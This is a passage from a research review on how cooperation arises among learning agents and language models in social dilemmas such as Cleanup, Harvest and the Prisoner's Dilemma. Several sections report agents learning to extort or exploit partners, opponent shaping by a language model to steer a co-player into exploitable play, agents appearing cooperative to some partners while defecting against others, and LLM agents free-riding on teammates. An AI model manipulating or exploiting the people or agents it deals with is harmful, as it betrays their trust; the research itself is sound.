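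The experiment also varied the inner reward. Agents had no inner reward, each had its own reward network, or all five players in an episode shared one. The shared networks formed a separate population. The system selected them on the group's total return but still selected the rest of each agent on individual return.

| Inner reward | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
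| None | Assortative | No improvement | No improvement |
| Each agent's own | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Each agent's own | Assortative | High | High |
| Shared by the group | Random | High | High |

A Harvest group earns about 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The successful conditions did about as well as the hand-designed inequity aversion from 2018. The error bands show variation among the agents in a population, not between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably evolution would find the same solutions again.

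### How often cooperators must meet

A simple calculation explains most of this pattern. Suppose a population has equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, who play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each agent meets its own type with probability p. A cooperator gets 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, so it averages 3p. A defector gets 1 against another defector and 4 against a cooperator, so it averages p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p.

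| Chance of meeting one's own type | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (random) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4/5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

A prosocial disposition can spread if enough of the benefit it creates goes to others with the same disposition. In a simple game, a cooperator loses 1 point and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does. If cooperators and defectors are equally common and each agent meets its own type with probability p, cooperators earn more only if p is above 2/3. More generally, whatever the numbers of each type, if an agent is certain to meet its own type in a fraction r of its games and meets a random member of the population in the rest, cooperators earn more when 3r is greater than 1. This is a form of Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives.

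Under random matching, r is zero and a defector is always 1 point ahead, even if the cooperators raise everyone's payoff. This fits the failure of individually selected inner rewards in Cleanup. An agent whose inner reward led it to clean would help feed four others but collect less food itself, so it would score below them and be replaced.

The moderate improvement in Harvest needs another explanation. Some inner rewards may have led agents to fine greedy neighbors, since a single envious agent was enough to slow the others in the 2018 experiments. In Harvest, agents with their own networks fined each other more than agents that shared a network, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether this caused the improvement.

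Assortative matching without an inner reward probably failed because the agents' learning algorithm counted only rewards within the current episode. An agent that stopped cleaning would drop in the ranking and get worse partners in its next episode, but it did not learn that its own behavior had caused this. The inner reward gave agents a reason to cooperate within the episode, and the matching then protected those that did.

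When all five players share a network, r is effectively 1 for the inner reward, so a prosocial inner reward never has to play against a selfish one. Selecting on the group's return ranks the networks in the same order as selecting on the average return of the players using each network, because that average is exactly a fifth of the group's total. This condition therefore shows that selection can discover a useful prosocial disposition when whole groups compete, but not that the disposition would survive if a selfish one appeared within the group. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread through the success of the groups that hold it.

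The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network's two internal units had large weights with opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a way of discouraging others from taking too many apples. This resembles the earlier finding that guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

### When agents choose their partners

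Wang and colleagues' assortative matching relied on an organizer with accurate records of how agents had behaved. Agents might produce the same effect if they could choose whom to play with. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a population of selfish learners this choice. In each round, every agent saw the others' most recent moves and picked a partner, which could not refuse. The two then played one Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above.

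With random partners, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, cooperation developed in stages:

- At first, agents chose badly and defected against everyone.
- After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, but mostly to exploit them.
- From about 5,000 episodes, more agents defected against partners that had defected last time, and exploitation fell sharply.
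- By 10,000 episodes, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents that others picked had cooperated in their last game. The population settled down after about 15,000.

In one closely examined run, agents that always cooperated received most of the partner selections at episode 2,500 but earned about as much as everyone else. Later, when many agents played tit-for-tat, the unconditional cooperators earned the most. They earned more than the tit-for-tat agents that protected them because an agent that punished a defector had a defection on its own record and attracted fewer partners in the next round.

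The payoffs show why popularity alone isn't enough. Suppose a fraction q of an agent's partners cooperate, whatever the agent has done before. A cooperator earns 3q per game and a defector earns 1 + 3q. To catch up, the cooperator must play more games:

| Partners that cooperate | Games a cooperator needs for each game a defector plays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.4 |

If partners instead copy an agent's last move, a steady cooperator gets 3 points per game and a steady defector gets 1, so the cooperator is ahead even if both play equally often. Being chosen also carried no risk in this experiment, because the lowest payoff was zero. If exploited agents lost points, a cooperator would be worse off each time an exploiter chose it.

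Partner choice also depends on having different kinds of partner to choose from. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyzed a rule under which two agents stay together if both cooperate and otherwise each get a new partner at random. If half the population always cooperates and half always defects, an agent that cooperates in the first round has a 75% chance of a cooperative partner in the second, compared with 50% for an agent that defects.

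In general, this advantage equals the variance in how likely members of the population are to cooperate. If all are equally likely, the variance is zero, and leaving a defector leads to a partner who is just as likely to defect. The variance can't be more than 1/4, so in a two-round game, an agent can gain by cooperating in the first round only if its partner's cooperation gives it more than four times what it loses by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the ratio is three, so two rounds are never enough. Longer partnerships make the condition easier to meet. Russell and colleagues also proved that, on average, their learners end up defecting if they always change partners or never do.

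### When others choose an agent to exploit it

The agents in these partner-choice experiments were all selfish, so the results show when cooperative behavior pays, but not how agents with prosocial training rewards would do. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, used almost the same game with a mixture of dispositions. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the others. Besides selfish agents, there were four prosocial types:

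- Utilitarian agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs.
- Kind agents received 5 points whenever they cooperated.
- Norm-following agents lost 5 points if they defected against a partner that had cooperated in its last game.
- Equality-seeking agents trained on how equal the two payoffs were.

Four antisocial types had roughly the opposite training rewards. For example, one received 5 points whenever it defected.

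Over 30,000 episodes, prosocial agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial ones. Being chosen as partners did not make up for the reward they lost by cooperating. When half the population was utilitarian or kind, about 70% of moves were cooperative by the end, but the lone selfish agent still mostly defected. When half the population was selfish, many of the other agents chose selfish partners about as often as any others.

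The norm-following agents earned the least. Their rule penalized them only for defecting against a cooperator, so they could not break it when paired with a known defector. They learned to seek out aggressive agents but cooperated with them anyway, and the aggressive agents learned to seek them out too. The norm-following agents did poorly more because the rule gave them a reason to avoid good partners than because they cared about others.

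In Anastassacos and colleagues' population, cooperators prospered once many of the agents choosing them also cooperated and punished defectors. Tennant and colleagues' populations included many agents that had no incentive to do either. Their results may understate how well prosocial agents usually do, since four of the nine agent types were designed to be antisocial. The totals also include the early episodes, before agents had learned whom to choose. Still, this is the most direct evidence here on how agents trained with a prosocial reward fare when agents can choose their partners, and it shows that they gain little from being chosen by exploiters.

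### What others need to know

Agents can't choose good partners unless they know how others have behaved. In the experiments above, each agent could see every other agent's last move. Leung, Turrini and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, removed this information, so agents remembered only what others had done to them. Fewer than 20% of games then ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when agents also learned about partner choice from games in which another agent had picked them.

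The researchers then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember what the players did. In a population of 30, this was enough to bring mutual cooperation above 90%. A cooperative agent therefore needs agents that weren't involved to learn about some of its good behavior, but it doesn't need a public record of everything it does.

A reputation can also help an agent that cannot choose its partner, by affecting how partners treat it. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired 500 selfish learners at random for single games. Each agent saw its own and its partner's reputation, either good or bad, and a central system updated reputations after each game according to a social norm. Under all four norms in the table, cooperating with a partner who had a good reputation earned an agent a good reputation, and defecting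 earned it a bad one. The norms differed in how they judged an agent whose partner had a bad reputation.

| Norm | Cooperating with a bad partner earns | Defecting against a bad partner earns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Cooperation survived only under the norms that let an agent defect against a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Under the Image Score norm, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own reputation, much as tit-for-tat players lost partners in the earlier experiment.

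Even under the successful norms, cooperation took over only once enough agents started treating good and bad partners differently. Stern Judging needed fewer such agents than Simple Standing. But under Stern Judging, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets a bad reputation whenever it helps a partner in bad standing. Whether a prosocial agent gains from its generosity through reputation therefore depends on the norm and on whether the agent is selective about whom it helps.

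### Which agents people choose

People may choose differently from learning agents. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play Coins with selfish agents (an orientation of 0°) and prosocial ones (45°). Unlike the 0° agents in the 2020 study of social value orientation, these selfish agents trained purely on their own reward. They also made one agent of each kind clumsy by replacing half its moves with random ones.

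In the main test of partner choice, 301 people each played one episode with one agent, rated how warm and competent it seemed, and then chose whether to play another episode with it or alone. Each extra point of warmth on a five-point scale went with 2.1 times higher odds of choosing the agent again, while perceived competence had no significant effect. Warmth predicted people's choices better than their own scores did.

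On average, people rated the prosocial agents 1.35 points warmer than the selfish ones. If the relationship between warmth and choice holds across that gap, being prosocial multiplied an agent's odds of being chosen for a second episode by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. This estimate is based on ratings rather than a direct comparison of how often people chose each agent.

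The agents gained nothing from being chosen, so the experiment doesn't show whether prosocial agents would earn back the points they gave up. But the estimate suggests how many points they could give up and still outscore selfish agents. Suppose an agent earns nothing when the person plays alone. With at most two episodes, the selfish agent plays 1.5 on average and the prosocial one 1.73, so the prosocial agent earns more in total if it gives up less than about 13% of its points per episode. If people kept making the same choice after every episode with the same odds, the averages would be 2 and 3.7 episodes, and the prosocial agent could give up as much as about 46%.

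In two other studies, 200 people compared all four agents. They preferred the prosocial agents, and among agents that seemed equally warm, they preferred those that seemed less competent. They also liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the skilled one. People may want a skilled partner in other games, but in this one skill made a selfish agent better at taking their coins. Liking an agent did not always stop people from exploiting it. Some participants took coins from the prosocial agents because it was easy, and felt guilty about it.

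*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which it is easier to measure how much a generous player gives up. A person with 10 points could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates, after asking both a question. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as it liked. Half the candidates were people, and half were bots running GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, with no instructions about how generous to be. In the first study, bots returned 19.1 points on average and people returned 11.4.

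When candidates' identities were hidden, this generosity did not make bots more popular than humans. People chose a bot in 41% of rounds and a human in 45%. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so they credited humans with some of what the bots returned. When chosen, a bot kept 10.9 points and a human 18.6. Multiplying by how often each was chosen gives about 4.5 points per round for bots and 8.4 for humans.

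A second study compared hidden identities with visible ones. When people could see which candidates were bots, they favored humans at first, choosing them 53% of the time and bots 36% in the first two rounds. In the second half of the ten-round game, after they had learned what each kind tended to return, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%.

Even then, the bots were only about 1.4 times as popular as the humans. With the returns from the first study, they would have needed to be 1.7 times as popular to keep as many points. The human candidates returned less instead of becoming more generous, which made up for being chosen less often and kept their earnings steady. Human candidates earned significantly less when identities were open only in a third study, in the second half of its 18-round game.

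## Selfish learners that come to cooperate

The agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' partner-choice experiment learned to cooperate even though each trained only on its own reward. Most experiments on prosocial training lack a control like this. If selfish agents can learn to cooperate, cooperative behavior alone doesn't show that an agent gives any weight to others' rewards.

### Larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack

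In 2017, Leibo and colleagues studied how the environment and the agents' own design affect cooperation between selfish learners. They used two games:

- In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. An agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no points, but the shooter then has the apples to itself. The researchers measured defection by how often agents fired.
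- In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. A wolf defects by hunting alone.

After 40 million training steps, agents in Gathering fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they rarely fired, because a single agent couldn't eat them all. These peaceful agents had the same selfish training reward as the aggressive ones. Wolves hunted together more when the group reward was larger. Some met before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

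The researchers also compared two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They explain this by saying that greater capacity helped agents learn whichever profitable behavior was more complicated. In Gathering that was defection, because shooting the other agent requires good aim, while collecting apples peacefully requires little attention to it. In Wolfpack it was cooperation, because hunting together takes coordination, while hunting alone is easy. The comparison covered only two small networks, so it doesn't establish how strong this effect is or whether it continues at larger sizes.

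More patient agents, which discounted delayed reward less, defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival increases an agent's reward only later. Foresight, like capacity, can help an agent exploit others as well as cooperate with them.

### Cooperating on condition

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 point and gives its partner 3. A partner that plays tit-for-tat returns those 3 points in the next round. In a long repeated game, a selfish player therefore does best by cooperating with such a partner, as long as it values a point in the next round at more than a third of a point now.

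Simple selfish learners rarely discover this, because their partners don't reciprocate at first. An agent that cooperates with such a partner loses 1 point and gets nothing in return, so both usually learn to defect. An agent that already reciprocates can change what its partner learns.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent of this kind for two-player games. It works in three steps:

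- The agent learns to estimate its own future reward for each combination of actions, and to predict how its partner will respond to each of its own actions.
- It estimates the partner's reward by swapping roles, using its own reward estimates as if it were in the partner's place. It trains a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected reward, and a hostile policy by subtracting it.
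- It begins with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would do. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

The agent sees the state of the game, both players' actions and its own reward, but never its partner's reward. Swapping roles requires that both players can choose from the same actions and have similar incentives, though their exact payoffs can differ.

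The cooperative policy is prosocial in the sense used here because it gives weight to an estimate of the partner's reward, so the experiment doesn't show purely selfish cooperation. It does allow a comparison between unconditional and conditional concern for a partner. The table shows approximate points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each agent played PPO, a standard selfish learner. The figures for the switching agent follow from the pair's total of 5.99 out of a possible 6.

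| Agent paired with PPO | The agent earns | PPO earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Switches between policies | 3 | 3 |
| Another PPO learner | 1 | 1 |

The always-cooperative agent earned less than a selfish one would have. The switching agent earned about three times as much as the selfish one, even when it learned both policies during its games with PPO. But PPO was the only outside learner it faced, and a partner that knew the threshold could probably defect just rarely enough to avoid punishment.

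Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can freeze each other. The pair's total was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 when PPO played the switching agent and 18 when it played the always-cooperative one. The uncertainties of 2 to 5 points are large enough to explain these differences. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner about twice as often as the always-cooperative one did, and freezing a partner as punishment also stops it from cleaning.

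### Anticipating what a partner will learn

The second route to cooperation is to take the partner's learning into account. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that does this directly. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters, θ₁, to raise its own expected return, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats its partner's parameters, θ₂, as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

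V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted next learning step, and η is its size. The step depends on θ₁ because the agent's behavior affects which changes would benefit the partner. If the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the partner's next step will probably be toward cooperation. LOLA accounts for the later benefit to the agent, which an ordinary learner ignores.

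In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The table shows an agent's reward per round, depending on its own method and its partner's.

| | Ordinary partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28 | −1.04 |

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat, while ordinary pairs learned to defect. An agent did better by using LOLA whichever partner it had. By contrast, giving weight to a partner's payoff in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma lowers an agent's own payoff against either kind of partner. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which refines LOLA, concludes that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes in the repeated game if they have a suitable learning rule.

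LOLA needs a lot of information about an agent's partner: its payoffs, and either its policy parameters or a model of its policy fitted to its actions. In Coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own color when they could see each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to infer the policy. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of color.

Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit LOLA by predicting LOLA's learning step. This agent earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than another LOLA agent would have. They noted that an opponent using a broader search might still exploit LOLA. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is also inconsistent, because a LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner even when the partner is using LOLA too.

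### How extortion turns into cooperation

Two agents that each try to influence the other for their own benefit can end up cooperating, though it isn't obvious why. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that such agents first learn to extort simpler learners, which means making cooperation the partner's best choice while keeping most of the benefit.

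For example, an extortionate agent in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game might cooperate half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point in that round and gains 1.5 on average in the next. A patient partner therefore does best by always cooperating. It then earns 1.5 points per round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the extortionate agent earns 3.5.

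When two extortionate agents meet, each gains by cooperating more, because its partner repays half its cooperation. In the analysis by Meulemans and colleagues, training two such agents against each other turned both into cooperators. But a group of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. They also had to train with ordinary learners to discover that their behavior could influence what a partner learned.

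This also explains some of LOLA's behavior. LOLA pairs cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead, but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. With a long look-ahead, each agent treated its partner as a simple learner to extort, and both attempts failed. One of these LOLA policies did extort a new ordinary learner when paired with it.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained learning-aware agents that need no access to their partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule. Each agent sees only a long history of play that spans several episodes, and its partner learns between episodes. In CleanUp-Lite, a game they introduced, these agents got ordinary learners to clean more and freeze others less. The ordinary learners also earned more than they did with agents trained by earlier methods. When learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly.

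### Learning about a partner within one game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced a similar result without giving agents a special rule for influencing other learners. Their agents played 100-round repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer its behavior from the game so far.

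The researchers tested the process one step at a time:

- Agents trained against fixed strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy and find a good response to it within a single game.
- This ability to adapt made them vulnerable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it.
- When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, first within a game and then in what they learned across games.

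When the researchers combined all this in a mixed population, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. If they removed the fixed strategies, or told agents who their partner was, the agents ended up defecting. An agent that knows its partner from the start has less need to adapt during the game, so its partner probably has less opportunity to influence it.

Partway through training, the agents started to cooperate with other learners while defecting heavily against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate. An observer who saw only their games with each other could mistake them for prosocial agents. With one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs of extortionate agents later fell back into mutual defection.

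### Using the same skill to exploit

A stronger learner may not need to cooperate if its partner is simple enough. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an outer training process to find a learning rule, DUOS, that gives an agent a high return over many games with the same partner. After training, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the history of its games.

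In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS and an ordinary learner both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. At these rates, DUOS would earn about 4.4 points per round and its partner about 0.6, less than the 1 point the partner would get from mutual defection. The exploitation depended on DUOS continuing to change its behavior. When the matches were rerun and DUOS kept its final policy fixed from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds.

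DUOS did learn to cooperate with copies of itself, and mutual cooperation between them eventually reached 99.8%. This doesn't clearly show that selfish learners come to cooperate, because in training games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of both returns, which is a prosocial reward. They used this reward only in games between copies, so the final rule could cooperate with copies and still exploit ordinary learners.

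DUOS had the highest average score in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, although it scored lower than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It did worse in Chicken, where it often did not give way to aggressive opponents, so both players crashed. Further training against agents designed to exploit it made it harder to exploit in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game. In Coins, it learned a rule close to an ordinary learner's and showed no sign of influencing its partner's learning.

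Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found that a small language model could use this skill either to exploit its partner or to benefit the pair. They trained one copy of the model to maximize its total reward over five episodes while its partner learned between episodes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary copies ended up defecting against each other, but the trained copy steered its partner into behavior it could exploit. In the Stag Hunt and a more cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method raised the pair's total reward.

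### A direct comparison with prosocial agents

None of the experiments on LOLA, DUOS, or the agents of Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues included agents trained simply on shared reward, so they can't show whether a learning-aware agent earns more for itself than a prosocial one would. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* does make this comparison.

Its method uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turns out than the agent expected. Ordinary training strengthens actions with a positive advantage. The new method replaces an agent's own advantage, A₁, with

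A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ so far) × A₂

where A₂ is the partner's current advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, training also favors actions that help its partner. If it has gone badly, training favors actions that hurt its partner. The extra term comes from the agent's interest in its own return, on the assumption that its partner is trying to maximize its return too. It acts like a concern for the partner that turns into hostility after bad treatment.

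One test was a negotiation in which two agents claimed between 0 and 5 units of each item. Each agent valued some items at 5 and others at 1, and its partner's values were the reverse. If each agent claims 5 units of the items it values at 5 and 1 unit of the others, both average about 2.2 points per item under the game's formula. If both claim 5 units of everything, they average 1.5.

Selfish PPO agents claimed as much of everything as they could. PPO agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards did well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them and they never learned to retaliate. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and still protected themselves against an agent that always claimed everything. In the Commons Harvest test with greedy bots, the selfish and prosocial baselines had rescaled scores between 0.39 and 0.94, compared with 1.63 for Advantage Alignment.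 The 1.63 came from the best of ten trained agents, so an average run may have scored lower.

The method needs information about the partner's rewards to estimate the partner's advantages. In the negotiation, the researchers let all agents see both sides' values so that the other agents weren't at a disadvantage. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to language models, with the aim of making them cooperative and hard to exploit.

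### Giving reward away

Selfish agents can also use part of their own reward to influence others. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let agents choose whether to add a gift to each action. In a group of N agents, the payoff of agent i becomes

new payoff = game payoff − gift given + (sum of the others' gifts)/(N − 1)

Gifts don't change the group's total reward. An agent only has to observe its own payoff after any gifts. It doesn't need to know its partner's policy or give any weight to its partner's reward.

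In a single-move game, giving always reduces the giver's own reward, whatever the others do. Wang and colleagues proved that agents therefore give nothing at any pure-strategy equilibrium, and that allowing gifts creates no new pure-strategy equilibria. So gifts can't make cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can affect which equilibrium agents reach in a Stag Hunt.

The gifting study used the same Stag Hunt payoffs as Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, but an agent that hunted alone lost 2, 6 or 10 points. When the loss is 6, a selfish agent should hunt only if its partner is at least 87.5% likely to hunt. Letting agents give gifts made joint hunting more likely in risky games, both in a mathematical model of learning and in experiments with trained agents. Agents gave gifts early in training and later stopped.

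Wang and colleagues argue that gifts reduce the risk of hunting. But in this scheme, an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so a gift can't change which action is better for it. The benefit must come from how gifts affect learning. For example, gifts that reduce the giver's reward lower its average, and many learning methods make an agent more likely to repeat actions that do better than average. An agent that already hunts often may then become more likely to hunt without giving a gift before it has learned to avoid the risk.

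Prosocial training instead lowers the required belief itself, from 87.5% to about 44% in this example, by giving equal weight to a partner's payoff. A prosocial agent keeps that disposition after training, so others may exploit it. A selfish agent that has learned to stop giving leaves others nothing to exploit, but until then a partner can accept its gifts and give nothing in return. Gifts might last in repeated games, where an agent can make its cooperation depend on receiving them, but Wang and colleagues had only preliminary results for these games.

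## Language models in the same dilemmas

Most of the agents described so far began with near-random behavior and learned a single game. A general-purpose language model starts with broad skills and with tendencies from its earlier training, such as splitting things equally. Some researchers train language models on games through self-play, but most test them without further training. They describe the game in a prompt, ask the model for a move, and record its payoff.

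It is harder to tell which agents are prosocial when they are language models. In the earlier experiments, researchers chose the training reward, so they knew how much weight an agent gave to others' rewards. A language model that cooperates may be giving weight to others' rewards, repeating a familiar pattern, or calculating that cooperation will benefit it. Models also differ in skill, so a cooperative model may earn more for reasons unrelated to its cooperation.

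### Five copies of one model

*OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, tests eight recent models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with partly hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colors and three shades, and agents have to turn dark waste into medium, then light, then clean water. They make cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs do anything, and agents learn which by trying them. In OpenHarvest, an apple is worth 1 point at its best stage of ripeness, which depends on the apple's color, and less at the other two. Picking an apple at its best stage may slow its regrowth.

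Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules. They can't communicate, but they keep notes from one trial to the next. The prompt tells each agent that only its own score counts. Each team played each game with three combinations of map and rules, one per random seed.

Teams of five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games and shared their rewards relatively evenly. In OpenCleanup, their returns jumped after the first trial and stayed high, while several other teams' returns peaked in the second trial and then declined.

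In nearly every team, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. This can be a sensible division of labor if total cleaning doesn't fall, and it didn't for Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemma 4 31B. In teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, total cleaning and returns both fell. The agents' notes suggest that some left the cleaning to others. After one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, and concluded that it could rely on its teammates to clean. In the same trial, one teammate had cleared 49 patches of waste and eaten no apples.

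No team kept the OpenHarvest orchard alive for a full trial. The Claude teams came closest because their agents worked out that they should leave apples to regrow. From the third trial on, however, almost all of these agents decided that holding back didn't benefit them because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, stripped the patches anyway.

| Team in OpenHarvest | Points per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent | Apples picked at the best stage |
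|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | about 16 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | about 14 | 52% |
| The other six models | 8.3 to 9.3 | 0.61 to 0.69 | about 13 to 14 | 35% to 46% |

Claude agents ate about 17% more apples (total points divided by points per apple) than the average of the other models and got about 29% more points from each. More than half of their advantage therefore came from picking apples at the right time, and the rest from having more apples to pick. Good timing is partly a skill, since most other models had discovered a similar share of the payoffs by the last trial but used that knowledge less. It also takes patience, which works only if teammates don't take the apple first.

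### One cooperative model among four others

In the mixed arena, each of the five agents ran on a different model: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash or Claude Opus 5.5. In OpenCleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning, even after noting that one other agent never cleaned. DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The orchard kept producing, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But the Claude agent's return was far lower than when it played with copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

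In OpenHarvest, the Claude agent still picked apples at their most valuable stage, but it stopped leaving any to regrow after seeing that most of them went to others. Its return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out about as fast as it did for those models' own teams. Although one agent can clean a river for all five, it can't stop the other four from eating the apples. In the 2018 version of Harvest, a single envious agent did slow the others down, because each of its fines took 50 points from them. In OpenHarvest, a zap only puts an agent out of action for 12 steps. One Claude agent noted that zapping the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

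The fall in Claude's return measures the effect of having worse co-players, not how much the agent lost by cleaning. Measuring that loss would require a Claude agent that stopped cleaning while playing with the same four co-players.

The closest evidence comes from a separate test in which GPT-6-Luna controlled all five agents. The prompt told some agents to care about the group's total and others to care only about their own score, so they differed in disposition but not in model. In OpenHarvest, an agent earned more by being selfish, however many of the others cared about the group. In OpenCleanup, an agent earned more by being selfish when the other four cared about the group, but when the other four were selfish, it earned more by caring about the group. If the same was true for Claude, its agent may have been making its best available choice even though it earned less than its neighbors,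 like the player who gives way in Chicken.

The comparison between models doesn't separate how prosocial they are from how capable they are. In the first trial of OpenCleanup, Claude teams cleared their first patch of waste after about 21 steps. Six of the other models took 58 to 70 steps, and the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, took 324. This gap probably reflects how quickly agents worked out the tools more than how generous they were. Three seeds is also a small sample given how much the maps and rules vary.

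### One program for every agent

A model can also write a program that plays the game for the agents. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write policies for ten agents in Gathering and Cleanup and revise them three times. All ten agents ran the same program, so none could gain by running a more selfish one. Gallego prompted the models to maximize the reward per agent, which in this set-up is equivalent to maximizing a common reward.

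Between revisions, Gallego gave the model either the average reward alone or the average reward plus four social measures: the group's total reward, equality, how late in the episode agents were still collecting apples, and how little they attacked each other.

| Game and model | Points per agent, reward only | Points per agent, with social measures | Equality, reward only | Equality, with social measures |
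|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | 179 | 275 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Cleanup, Claude | 114 | 137 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 458 | 459 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude | 347 | 353 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Equality can be negative here because agents lose a point when they clean, which leaves some with negative totals. The low equality scores mean that a few agents lost points cleaning while the rest ate.

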